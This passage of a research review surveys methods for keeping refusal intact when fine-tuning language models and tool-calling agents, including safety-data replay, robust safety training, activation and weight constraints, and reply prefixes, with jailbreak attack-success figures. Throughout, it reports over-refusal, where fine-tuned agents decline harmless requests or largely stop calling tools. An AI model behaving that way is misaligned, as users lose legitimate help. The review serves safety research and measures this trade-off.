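Overconfidence varies widely among larger search agents. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), calibration error was 55% to 69% for GPT-4.1 and 9% to 14% for GPT-5, depending on the search engine. On the Korean questions in *K-BrowseComp* (2026), it was 32% for GPT-5.5, 18% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 57% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models differ in too many ways for these results to show how tool training affected any of them.

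Even poorly calibrated confidence can be useful for ranking answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that web agents were right at most 53% of the time when they stated 90% to 94% confidence, but almost never right when they stated less than 70%. A before-and-after test of function-calling training should therefore measure both the level of confidence and how well it separates right calls from wrong ones. It should also include factual questions answered without tools, to show whether any change in confidence extends beyond tool calls.

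## Trials of mixing safety data back into training

Ordinary tool-calling data don't train a model to refuse, so researchers mix in examples of refusal to preserve this behaviour, a method called safety replay. A few hundred examples can sharply reduce harmful answers, but they often make the model decline harmless requests too. In one test, a tool-calling model largely stopped calling tools.

### The mixture

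If a developer trains on N examples and devotes a share r of them to safety, the mixture is

$$N = \underbrace{rN}_{\text{safety examples}} + \underbrace{(1-r)N}_{\text{task examples}}$$

Training on it amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safety}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

where each L is the average loss on that kind of example. With 10,000 examples and r = 0.1, the developer uses 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 tool tasks, and λ is 0.11.

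For a tool-calling model, the 1,000 safety examples should resemble its usual tasks. Perhaps 700 would show the model refusing harmful requests that it has the tools to carry out, such as a request to email a threat. These examples should include tools because models often carry out with tools what they refuse in chat. The other 300 would show the model carrying out harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a request to email a firm reminder about an unpaid bill. Without these, the model could learn to avoid calling tools whenever a request contains an alarming word.

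The share r can overstate how much of the training goes to safety data if the loss is averaged over tokens. For example, if a refusal is 30 tokens long and the calls and answer in a tool task total 200, the 700 refusals make up 7% of the examples but only about 1% of the tokens that the model learns to produce.

The same idea can protect honesty, as when researchers restored abstention by mixing unanswerable questions into reinforcement learning.

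### Safety data that make a model less safe

Public collections of safety examples differ greatly in quality. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on five harmless tasks, such as school maths and medical questions. They varied the safety data, which made up 10% of the mixture. The table shows the average share of harmful replies after fine-tuning.

| Safety data | OLMo2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
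|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Generated by the model itself | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

Three of the four models did much worse with BeaverTails mixed in than with no safety data. This is probably because many BeaverTails answers engage with a harmful request instead of refusing it, so training on them teaches the model to answer such requests.

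The last row shows generative replay, the method Fang and colleagues propose. Developers rarely publish the data they used for safety training, so the model writes its own substitute. It generates requests on safety topics and then answers them. A second model checks the answers, and the researchers replace the unsafe ones with safe ones. OLMo2's developers did publish their safety data, so the researchers could compare the two directly. OLMo2 gave harmful replies 0.60% of the time with the original data and 0.50% with the generated data. But the rate was below 1% even without safety data, so this comparison could show little difference.

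Most of the benefit for Llama 3 came from correcting its unsafe answers. Replaying its own requests and answers unchanged lowered the harmful rate only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Deleting the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, and correcting them to 0.58%. Generative replay therefore taught the model to refuse requests it had previously answered, rather than only preserving its old behaviour.

Task accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, though Mistral's score on a pronoun test fell from 82.4% to 73.1%. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the harmful rate of 0.58% could mean that the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it refused more requests of every kind.

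### Selecting by refusal, topic and weakness

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) examines which safety examples developers should choose when they can add only a few. It sorts the examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. In trials that added 50 examples of one type to 20,000 everyday instructions, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

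The researchers then combined this filter with even coverage of topics such as violence, fraud and privacy. With 150 safety examples, attacks succeeded 27.4% of the time when the researchers picked examples at random and 20.4% when they picked refusals evenly across topics. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 7.1% and 6.3%. Careful selection therefore reduces the amount of safety data needed, but it makes little difference with 1,000 examples.

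Pham and colleagues describe their starting model only as LLaMA 2 7B, which is also the name of the version without chat training. If they used that version, they measured how quickly a model learns to refuse rather than how well it retains refusal it has already learned.

A third way to select is to look for refusals that the model lacks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, first record a model's activations on known refusals and on known harmful answers. Any request and answer then gets a score R, which is higher the more its activations resemble those of the refusals. For each candidate request x, the method compares the safe answer in the collection with the answer the model gives by itself:

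$$\text{gap} = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}})$$

*DataRx* considers only refusals of harmful requests and keeps those with the largest gaps. A large gap means the model would not have refused by itself. The researchers added one safety example for every 100 task examples and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over seven tasks.

| Safety data, about 1% | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
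|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, at random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals across topics | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, largest gaps | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, at random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, refusals across topics | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, largest gaps | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

With BeaverTails, keeping only refusals and spreading them across topics gave about two-thirds to three-quarters of the total improvement over random selection, and the gap score added the rest. With Aegis, a cleaner dataset, the gap score improved on the simpler method by only 1 to 3 points. The dataset often mattered more than how examples were selected from it, since random examples from Aegis beat the best selection from BeaverTails for both Llama 3 and Mistral.

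A smaller experiment in *DataRx* isolates the value of examples that correct a weakness. It divides harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered, and pairs all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. All three models had a lower attack success rate after training on the requests they had answered than after training on those they had refused. This agrees with the effect of corrected answers on Llama 3.

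### When more safety data backfires

Fang and colleagues tried values of r up to 0.3 and found that 0.1 was enough. Larger values often made the models less safe again. On one set of jailbreaks, Llama 3's rate of harmful responses after maths training rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as r approached 0.3.

Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data makes it harder for the model to recognize what is unsafe. Alternatively, the useful examples may have run out. They aimed for equal numbers of corrected and ordinary safety answers, but fewer than 10% of the generated answers were unsafe and needed correcting. A larger r may therefore have diluted the corrections with answers the model already gave. Their theory does not predict the reversal, because its upper limit on lost safety shrinks as λ grows.

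*DataRx* also tested different ratios, with maths as the task. Models with lower ASR generally over-refused more on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Adding more BeaverTails examples, chosen at random, made the models less safe. Adding a little Aegis data cut ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it, perhaps because the model overfitted to the topics in the sample. Pham and colleagues also found that models rejected harmless questions after training with too many safety examples.

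No single percentage of safety data is therefore right for every model, so developers have to measure harm and over-refusal at several percentages. If the safety data is poor, adding 10% can do more damage than adding none.

### Supplied answers and matched outputs

Safety replay can use its examples to train the model either to reproduce a supplied answer or to keep giving the outputs it gave before fine-tuning. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) separated these two uses.

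They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the same 500 safety examples accompanied every task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests, worded to look suspicious, with helpful answers. The loss was

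$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha L_{\text{match}}$$

The first two terms are the ordinary SFT loss on the task examples and on the supplied safety answers. The third is the mean squared difference between the logits of the model in training and those of a frozen copy of the original model. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the training.

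Suppose that, on some harmful request, the original model gives a 60% chance to a word that opens a refusal and 40% to one that opens a helpful answer. Training on the supplied refusal teaches the model to refuse as the example does, so it keeps pushing the 60% towards 100%. Output matching preserves the original model's behaviour, so it has no effect at 60% and pushes the probability back if it rises or falls.

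The table shows the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. Over-refusal here is the share of requests declined in OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, ASR | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
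| With supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

On Mistral, supplied answers cut ASR to 51.1 points below the original model's but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Output matching lowered ASR by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Output matching prevented the damage from fine-tuning but kept Mistral's original weakness, because it doesn't discourage the model from answering harmful requests that it already answered. On Llama, it preserved the opposite fault of refusing nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests.

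The "tasks only" row also shows why a single measure is misleading. Llama's over-refusal fell by 61 points, which looks like an improvement on its own, but its ASR rose by 32 points.

Mistral over-refused slightly less with both signals than with supplied answers alone, but its ASR was 6 points higher. The two effects are not additive, since supplied answers reduced ASR by 68.6 points when used alone (69.6 to 1.0) but by only 39.6 when added to output matching (46.7 to 7.1). Part of that difference arises because an ASR of 46.7% cannot fall by 68.6 points.

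The combination looks better on XSTest, a milder test of over-refusal. Llama declined 4.8% of harmless prompts originally, 24.9% with supplied answers and 10.5% with the combination.

### How far the cost of over-refusal applies

The 500 safety examples had more influence in this experiment than they would in a simple mixture. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the loss on task text and on safety text separately, then weighted the two averages equally. In any batch that contained safety examples, those few examples therefore counted as much as all the task examples together. In a simple mixture with 5,000 task examples, the 500 safety examples would have about a tenth of the task examples' total weight. The stronger weighting probably contributed to the large rise in over-refusal, so a developer who just mixes in 9% safety data may see a smaller rise.

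The proportion of harmless lookalikes also affects the results. When the researchers used 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples instead of 350 and 150, Mistral's over-refusal with both signals fell by 11 to 15 points in the two task orders tested, while ASR rose by 1 to 6 points.

The results also qualify the advice to choose requests that the model fails to refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused, and supplied answers still brought Mistral's ASR down to 1%. Easy examples are apparently sufficient when safety examples make up enough of the data. Choosing requests that the model fails to refuse may matter more when they make up only 1%.

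The main contrast held across three random seeds. Task-only training with the same number of updates as the replay runs gave an ASR within 3.3 points of the ordinary task-only run, so the extra updates don't explain the gaps. Without replay, Mistral's final ASR ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% across six task orders and was highest when science questions came last. With both signals, it stayed between 6.2% and 8.8%.

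Scores on the three tasks do not reflect over-refusal. Mistral's code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever signals it trained with, even in versions that refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Projecting Llama's weight changes after training also lowered ASR and raised over-refusal, so the trade-off is not specific to replay.

None of the three tasks involved tools. Code completion is the closest, but it does not require a model to decide whether to act.

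### Refusal without the original refusal direction

If fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing the model's refusal direction, a repair should presumably preserve that direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far the direction turned using its cosine similarity to the original, where 1 means no change.

Output matching kept the direction almost fixed, with a similarity of 0.976 in Mistral and 0.995 in Llama. Supplied answers lowered the similarity to 0.718 and 0.827, but gave the lowest attack success rate for each model. Task-only training lowered it to a similar level in Mistral, 0.737, and had the highest attack success rate. A change in the direction can therefore accompany either more refusal or less, so measuring it can't replace testing behaviour.

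The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama, 71% after output matching, and only 6% after training on supplied answers. The model trained on supplied answers still refused, but its refusals no longer depended much on the direction the researchers had measured.

They measured the direction at one layer and tested 60 prompts, so a different direction or layer might account for the remaining refusals. The difference was smaller in Mistral (19% with supplied answers and 32% with output matching). Still, the Llama result suggests that replay can create a new mechanism for refusal instead of restoring the old one.

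### Safety examples with tools

In *ToolSafety*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) mixed safety data into a full-scale function-calling training run. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 200,000 harmless tool examples, both with and without 14,290 safety examples (6.7% of the mixture).

Some of the safety examples are harmful requests. In others, the request is harmless but a tool returns something harmful. For example, a user asks the model to extract the text from an image, the text turns out to be hateful, and the model declines to pass it on. In another group, the harmful result comes at the end of a chain of two to five tool calls. Declining is debatable in such cases, since a content moderator might need the text.

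| Measure | Llama, tool data only | Llama, with safety data | Qwen, tool data only | Qwen, with safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on AgentHarm | 10.8% | 76.1% | 18.2% | 86.9% |
| Harm score on AgentHarm | 36.4% | 5.1% | 35.4% | 7.4% |
| Refusal after a harmful tool result, several steps | 0.6% | 77.3% | 1.7% | 96.5% |
| BFCL, overall | 44.5% | 43.7% | 44.4% | 43.6% |
| BFCL, no call when no tool fits | 84.0% | 80.3% | 79.1% | 73.7% |

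The safety data greatly increased refusal and reduced the overall function-calling score by less than a point. Both models got slightly worse at abstaining when no tool fits, so learning to refuse harmful requests evidently does not teach a model that skill.

The training also carried over to new tools. None of the tool names in AgentHarm appear in *ToolSafety*, though most of the tools have close counterparts there. With a jailbreak, however, Llama's refusal rate on AgentHarm fell to 65.9% and its harm score rose to 15.0%.

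The comparison shows what safety data add to a tool-calling fine-tune, but little about how much refusal the tool data had removed. Xie and colleagues leave the original models out of their main results because these are much worse at using tools. A preliminary comparison gives the original models' refusal rate as about 75% on harmful requests that need one call. The rates after training on tool data alone were 74.6% and 76.4%, so close that the figures given for the original models may also come from the tool-trained ones. For AgentHarm, Xie and colleagues reproduce the published refusal rate of 93.9% for the original Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10.8% after training on tool data alone. The implied loss of 83 points is unreliable because refusal on AgentHarm depends heavily on the set-up. Sun and colleagues, using a different judge, found that the same original model handled only about 35%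 of AgentHarm's harmful tasks safely. For Qwen2.5-7B the loss seems small. *AgentAlign* reports a refusal rate of 21.6% before any training, compared with 18.2% after tool training in Xie and colleagues' study.

Xie and colleagues also trained Llama on different amounts of data. With 20,000 harmless tool examples and 1,000 safety examples, it declined 26 of AgentHarm's 176 harmless tasks (14.8%). With ten times as much of both, it declined 4. The ratio was 20 to 1 in both runs, so the amount of harmless practice must matter as well as the ratio. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model mistakenly refused tasks after the smaller run because it had not learned to use its tools properly. A developer with a small set of tool examples may therefore need a lower share of safety data than one with a large set.

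### Pairs of harmful and harmless tool tasks

*AgentAlign*, by Zhang and colleagues, matches harmless requests to harmful ones more carefully. It starts from 240 short sequences of actions, such as searching the web, writing a file and sending a message. A language model turns each sequence into both harmful and harmless requests that use the same actions. Mistral Large supplied the successful tool calls for harmless tasks, and Claude 3.5 Haiku supplied the refusals.

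| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

Two of the three models became better at AgentHarm's harmless tasks while refusing many more of its harmful ones. This result depended on including harmless examples in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues left them out of Qwen2.5-7B's training, the model's score on harmless tasks dropped to about 35% and it refused more of those tasks.

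Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests raised the trained Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful tasks further, to 97.2%. It also made the model refuse 29.0% of the harmless ones, so even training on matched pairs doesn't remove the trade-off.

### Why a second test of the same data found a collapse

Sun and colleagues later trained Qwen3-4B on the same 18,749 examples. The model became much safer on three test sets, but it also became so cautious that it largely stopped making tool calls. Its success on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 64.0% to 17.0%, and its score on API-Bank, which has 207 tasks for services such as banking and scheduling, fell from 85.6% to 64.8%.

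Of the two utility tests, only AgentHarm's harmless tasks have the same form as *AgentAlign*'s training examples, in which the user gives all the necessary information in one request. Zhang and colleagues say their data contain no conversations in which the user adds requirements along the way. BFCL's multi-turn tasks are such conversations, and scoring depends on whether a simulated system ends up in exactly the right state, so a model that declines or hesitates once can fail the whole task.

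A modest drop in accuracy on each call could produce such a collapse. The API-Bank score fell to 76% of its earlier level. If the chance of getting each call right fell by the same proportion, a task that needed five calls would succeed about a quarter as often (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25), and a 64% success rate would fall to about 16%.

Qwen2.5-7B also improved on AgentHarm's harmless tasks when partial credit is excluded. It completed 16.5% of them perfectly before *AgentAlign* training and 36.4% afterwards, so partial credit does not explain the disagreement.

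The starting models probably matter more. Qwen2.5-7B was a fairly weak agent and had a lot to learn from Mistral Large's examples, while Qwen3-4B was already good at calling tools and had less to learn from them. Ministral-8B, the most capable of Zhang and colleagues' three models on harmless tasks, was also the only one that got worse.

*AgentAlign* also has a high share of refusals, at least a quarter of its examples, compared with 6.7% safety examples in *ToolSafety*. But the retest didn't include a model trained only on the harmless part of the data, so it doesn't establish that the refusals caused the collapse. Kovalenko and Redchych's office agent also learned to decline far too often, even though its training data contained no harmful requests. Testing Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B on BFCL's multi-turn tasks would help separate the effect of the data from the effect of the starting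 model.

*ToolSafety* may have missed a similar loss. Its Llama and Qwen models passed only 9% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks after training on tool data alone, and 11.5% and 8.8%, respectively, when safety data was added. With scores that low, the test can hardly detect whether the models got worse at longer conversations.

### Refusals without tools

Safety training data that include tool use are expensive to make, so it would help if training on ordinary chat refusals also worked when models have tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* tested this in a small trial by training models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. In three models that still called a web tool for harmless requests, the training reduced calls for harmful requests but did not eliminate them.

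The condition about harmless requests matters because a model that stops calling tools altogether also stops making harmful calls. The trial used one recipe and one random seed, so it is stronger evidence that chat refusals can carry over than that they do so reliably.

### Refusal, over-refusal and tool skill in one trial

*ToolSafety* comes closest to the trial a developer of a function-calling model would want. It mixes safety data into a large set of harmless tool examples, includes a control trained only on the tool data, and measures both refusal and function-calling skill. But it reports over-refusal only for the Llama models in its test of different amounts of safety data, not for the control or for Qwen.

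*AgentAlign* measures refusal, over-refusal and success on harmless tasks for each of three models, but all three measures come from AgentHarm. The retest suggests that AgentHarm's harmless tasks can fail to detect a serious loss of skill. *AgentAlign*'s only control without harmful requests is the side experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. Kang and colleagues' computer-use agent also became much safer when its training included safety tasks, but it worked through a screen instead of function calls.

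A more complete trial would start from a model that already handles multi-turn tool tasks well. It would compare a version trained on tool data alone, one with added refusals, and one with both refusals and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It would test each version and the original model on the same paired harmful and harmless requests, long tool conversations, and requests that no available tool can serve. The last test matters because *ToolSafety*'s models became safer but slightly worse at recognising when to make no call. None of these replay trials measured stated confidence.

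## Repairs that change the training method, the weights or the prompt

A developer with no suitable safety examples can still protect refusal by starting from a model built to withstand further training, limiting what the fine-tune changes, undoing part of the change afterwards, or altering the prompt or the start of each reply. The last option has the best evidence for agents. Except for the reward penalty that Yang and colleagues gave their search agents, the evidence for the other repairs comes only from models fine-tuned on text without tools.

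### Safety training built to survive later updates

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the safety training that comes before any fine-tune. Their method, FRPO, is a version of GRPO. Ordinary GRPO maximises a model's average reward. FRPO maximises the reward that would remain after the most damaging fine-tune within a set distance:

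$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert \pi) \le \rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]$$

Here π is the model in safety training, Q is any later version of it, and r is the reward. The KL divergence measures how far Q's output probabilities have moved from π's, and ρ is the limit on that distance.

Nobody could try every possible fine-tune, but the inner problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, it turns the objective into

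$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

A small λ gives more weight to the worst answers, and a very large one gives nearly the ordinary average. Suppose one model always gets 0.9 on a harmful request, while another gets 1 on 95% of its attempts and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.95, but with λ = 0.2 it scores only 0.575, while the first still scores 0.9. The second model's lower score reflects the risk that a later fine-tune could easily make its rare bad answers more common.

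Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the models in three ways:

- After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Alpaca's everyday instructions, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models.
- After SFT on school maths, they also refused more, especially Mistral. The FRPO version of Mistral learned the maths equally well, rising from 48.7% to 56.2%, compared with 48.4% to 55.5% for the GRPO version.
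- After reinforcement learning (RL) on human-style preferences for helpful answers, FRPO offered a trade-off instead of a clear gain. Smaller values of λ preserved more safety, and larger ones gave slightly more helpful answers.

The clearest figures come from a test of maths skill, not safety. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by GRPO and by FRPO with λ = 2 both scored 73.0% on a maths test. After a further fine-tune on 25,000 coding examples, the GRPO version scored 42.3% and the FRPO version 64.5%, while both improved by similar amounts at coding. The result depended heavily on λ, and FRPO with λ = 10 scored only 44.5% after the fine-tune. The best value was ten times the one used for safety. This fits the theory, under which λ should grow with the spread of the rewards, because that spread was about ten times wider in maths.

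FRPO protects a model only against fine-tunes that stay within the assumed distance. In 48 trial fine-tunes of Mistral on everyday instructions or maths, most stayed within a KL divergence of 0.3 per token, and beyond that the model's helpfulness collapsed. Tool calls look very different from chat, so a tool-calling fine-tune might move a model further without making it useless. Measuring how far such a fine-tune moves the model would be an easy first check.

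The reward for harmless requests discourages over-refusal during safety training, and FRPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on those requests. But a helpfulness score is only an indirect measure of over-refusal after the fine-tune. Low harm can be misleading without a helpfulness score. A Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering seemed safe after the maths fine-tune, but its helpfulness score had fallen to about 0.1.

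### Limits on changes to refusal-related activations

RefusalGuard, by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, acts during the fine-tune. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations instead. If an edit changes an activation from h to h̃, the training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert P(\tilde{h} - h) \rVert^2$$

where P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the original model's refusal directions. An edit that moves an activation 3 units along those directions and 4 units at right angles to them adds 9λ to the loss. The 4 units cost nothing, so the model can use them to learn the task.

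The main experiments used ten harmful training examples, but others used only harmless data. The table compares LoRA with RefusalGuard after fine-tuning on the harmless data. The harm columns show AdvBench results, and "rated most harmful" means an answer received the highest or nearly the highest harm rating.

| Model and training data | Attack success rate (ASR), LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Rated most harmful, LoRA | Rated most harmful, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
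|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, maths | 42.0% | 5.0% | 48% | 28% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 36.0% | 3.5% | 42% | 24% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 35.0% | 4.0% | 42% | 24% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 44% | 26% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The two measures of harm are hard to reconcile. After maths training with RefusalGuard, Llama refused 96.5% of the requests, so at most 3.5% of its answers should have been seriously harmful, yet 24% received the highest harm ratings. Either many apparent refusals went on to give harmful help, or one of the scorers was unreliable. RefusalGuard prevented about nine-tenths of the harm seen with LoRA when judged by ASR, but less than half when judged by the harm ratings.

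The comparison with LoRA also mixes two changes, the frozen weights and the penalty. Another test on Llama-3.1-8B varied only the penalty's strength, λ. ASR was 41% without the penalty, 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, which was the same as before fine-tuning. The score on useful tasks fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. The penalty therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in ASR.

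Asif and Mohammadi Amiri didn't test over-refusal, which matters for a method that produces refusal rates above 93%. They also didn't train on tool use, where protecting the refusal directions may not be enough. For example, RefusalGuard's penalty would hardly have applied to the shift towards harmful queries in Yang and colleagues' Qwen search agent, because that shift was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

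### Averaging the weights during training

Smaller or smoother updates might also preserve refusal. FINCH, which Prashant and colleagues tested on factual honesty, adjusts the learning rate for this purpose. Another approach is to average the weights over training steps. Promptfoo's *Optimization-Induced Safety Degradation* (2025), a database entry summarising the paper *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning*, gives the rule as

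$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\, \bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1 - \eta)\, \theta_t$$

where θ is the current set of weights, θ̄ is the running average, and η is between 0.1 and 0.25.

The paper's experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and three smaller chat models. On everyday instructions, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from under 1% to about 16% with ordinary settings. Promptfoo recommends averaging as a remedy but gives no ASR for models trained with it.

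The rule itself gives little reason to expect a large effect. If training continues from the current weights and the average is only a by-product, the original weights' share of the average shrinks quickly. With η = 0.25, it is just 0.1% after five steps. If each step starts from the average instead, the rule makes every step 10% to 25% smaller, which a lower learning rate would also do.

The other recommendations may therefore matter more. They include a learning rate of 0.00002 or less and batches of at least 88 examples, and both agree with Qi and colleagues' 2023 results. Developers can easily try these settings on tool data. But a lower learning rate may also make a model learn tool calls more slowly, so developers need to compare models that call tools equally well.

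### Projecting the weight changes afterwards

SafeLoRA repairs a model after a LoRA fine-tune. For each weight matrix, it computes V, the difference between the chat model and the version that existed before chat training. V stands for what safety training changed, although it also contains everything else the model learned in becoming a chat model. SafeLoRA then builds

$$P = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

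and compares the fine-tune's change to the matrix, ΔW, with PΔW. If their cosine similarity is at or below a threshold τ, SafeLoRA replaces ΔW with PΔW. Otherwise it leaves the change alone.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA with τ = 0.5 to the models they had fine-tuned on code, German news and science questions. The table compares the results with those of output matching, the form of safety replay that keeps a model's outputs close to those of the original model.

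| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned | With SafeLoRA | With output matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ASR | 5.8% | 38.3% | 20.3% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, over-refusal | 72.4% | 11.1% | 43.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral-7B, ASR | 52.1% | 69.6% | 72.4% | 46.7% |

SafeLoRA moved Llama slightly more than halfway back to the original model on both measures, as one would expect if it had simply undone about half of the fine-tune. The projection P can shrink a change as well as redirect it, which makes this explanation more plausible. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure task performance after the projection, so their results can't show whether the models kept what they had learned.

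Mistral became no safer at τ = 0.5. In a separate test on one task order, its ASR was 77.5% at that threshold and 50.4% at τ = 1, close to the original 52.1%. At τ = 1, SafeLoRA replaces the change in every matrix, so little of the fine-tune's effect may have remained. Replacing only the ten matrices with the lowest similarity barely changed Llama's ASR, which was 36.5%, and left Mistral's at 74.7%.

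These results are for one untuned setting and don't rule out a better one. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that SafeLoRA helped on one combination of model and task and made another less safe. A developer would have to choose τ by testing harm, over-refusal and tool skill together.

### Choosing how each reply begins

Hahm and colleagues proposed a repair called PING for the web and coding agents they had fine-tuned. It leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed sentence to the start of every reply. An automatic search finds the sentence:

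1. A capable model such as GPT-4o proposes several openings, five per round for the web agents.
2. The agent attempts a few harmless and harmful tasks with each opening. The web search used seven of each.
3. Each opening gets one score for harmless tasks and one for refusing harmful tasks. Both run from 0 to 1, so a perfect total is 2.
4. GPT-4o sees the three best openings by each score and by the total, and proposes new ones. If no total has reached a threshold (1.5 for web agents), GPT-4o gets no examples, which encourages variety.
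5. After the last round, the search keeps the opening with the highest total.

The web search ran for 20 rounds, but trying about 25 openings was usually enough to find a good one. The sentence chosen for Gemini was "As a prudent and ethical assistant, I will avoid the potential risk." Most of the others were promises to help with harmless tasks and refuse harmful ones.

The table shows the results for the fine-tuned coding agents, without and with PING.

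| Coding agent | Refusal of risky code | Success on harmless chores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 35.6% | 71.8% → 68.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.5% → 63.5% | 72.6% → 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% → 29.9% | 85.5% → 82.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% → 73.0% | 70.2% → 71.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 3.2% → 69.5% | 83.9% → 79.0% |

Hahm and colleagues report that refusal rose by an average of 44.6 points on code tasks and 68.3 points on web tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points in both. Results differed widely between models, and Llama and Qwen2.5 still failed to refuse about two-thirds of the risky code requests.

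On web tasks, PING raised the Llama agent's refusal rate to 79.4% and cut its ASR from 61.9% to 9.5%. The fixed opening "I can't" made the same agent refuse every harmful web task, but it cut success on harmless ones by more than half. PING lowered no agent's success rate by more than 5 points. The likely reason for the difference is that "I can't" already begins a refusal, while PING's sentences mention both helping and refusing and leave the decision open.

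The small drop in success rate may understate over-refusal. The Llama agent failed more than three-quarters of the harmless web tasks anyway, and refusing a task it would have failed doesn't lower its success rate. The household chores used to test the coding agents look nothing like risky code, so they can't show whether PING makes an agent refuse harmless code that seems dangerous. The search is also a weak safeguard, because an opening that causes no refusals in seven harmless tasks could still have a true over-refusal rate of about 35%.

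The position of the sentence can matter as much as its wording, though some models don't need it at the start of the reply. When Hahm and colleagues optimised a sentence for the end of the user's message instead, the Llama web agent refused only 14.3% of harmful tasks. They also used the user's message for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, because they couldn't control how those models began their replies, and refusal still rose by 36 and 66 points respectively.

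### Safety prompts added only at use

A simpler repair is to fine-tune without safety instructions and add them to the system prompt once the model is in use. Lyu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". The idea is that fine-tuning changes a model most under the prompts it was trained with, so an unfamiliar safety prompt can bring back some of its earlier caution.

Hahm and colleagues used this method as a baseline for PING. In their web prompt, they told the agent to decide first whether a task was safe, print its verdict and refuse if the task was harmful. They gave this rule priority over all others but kept the line telling the agent to try not to reject the user's demand. PING produced more refusals than the safety prompt for all three open models, on both web and coding tasks. It also beat a prompt with five harmful and five harmless example requests.

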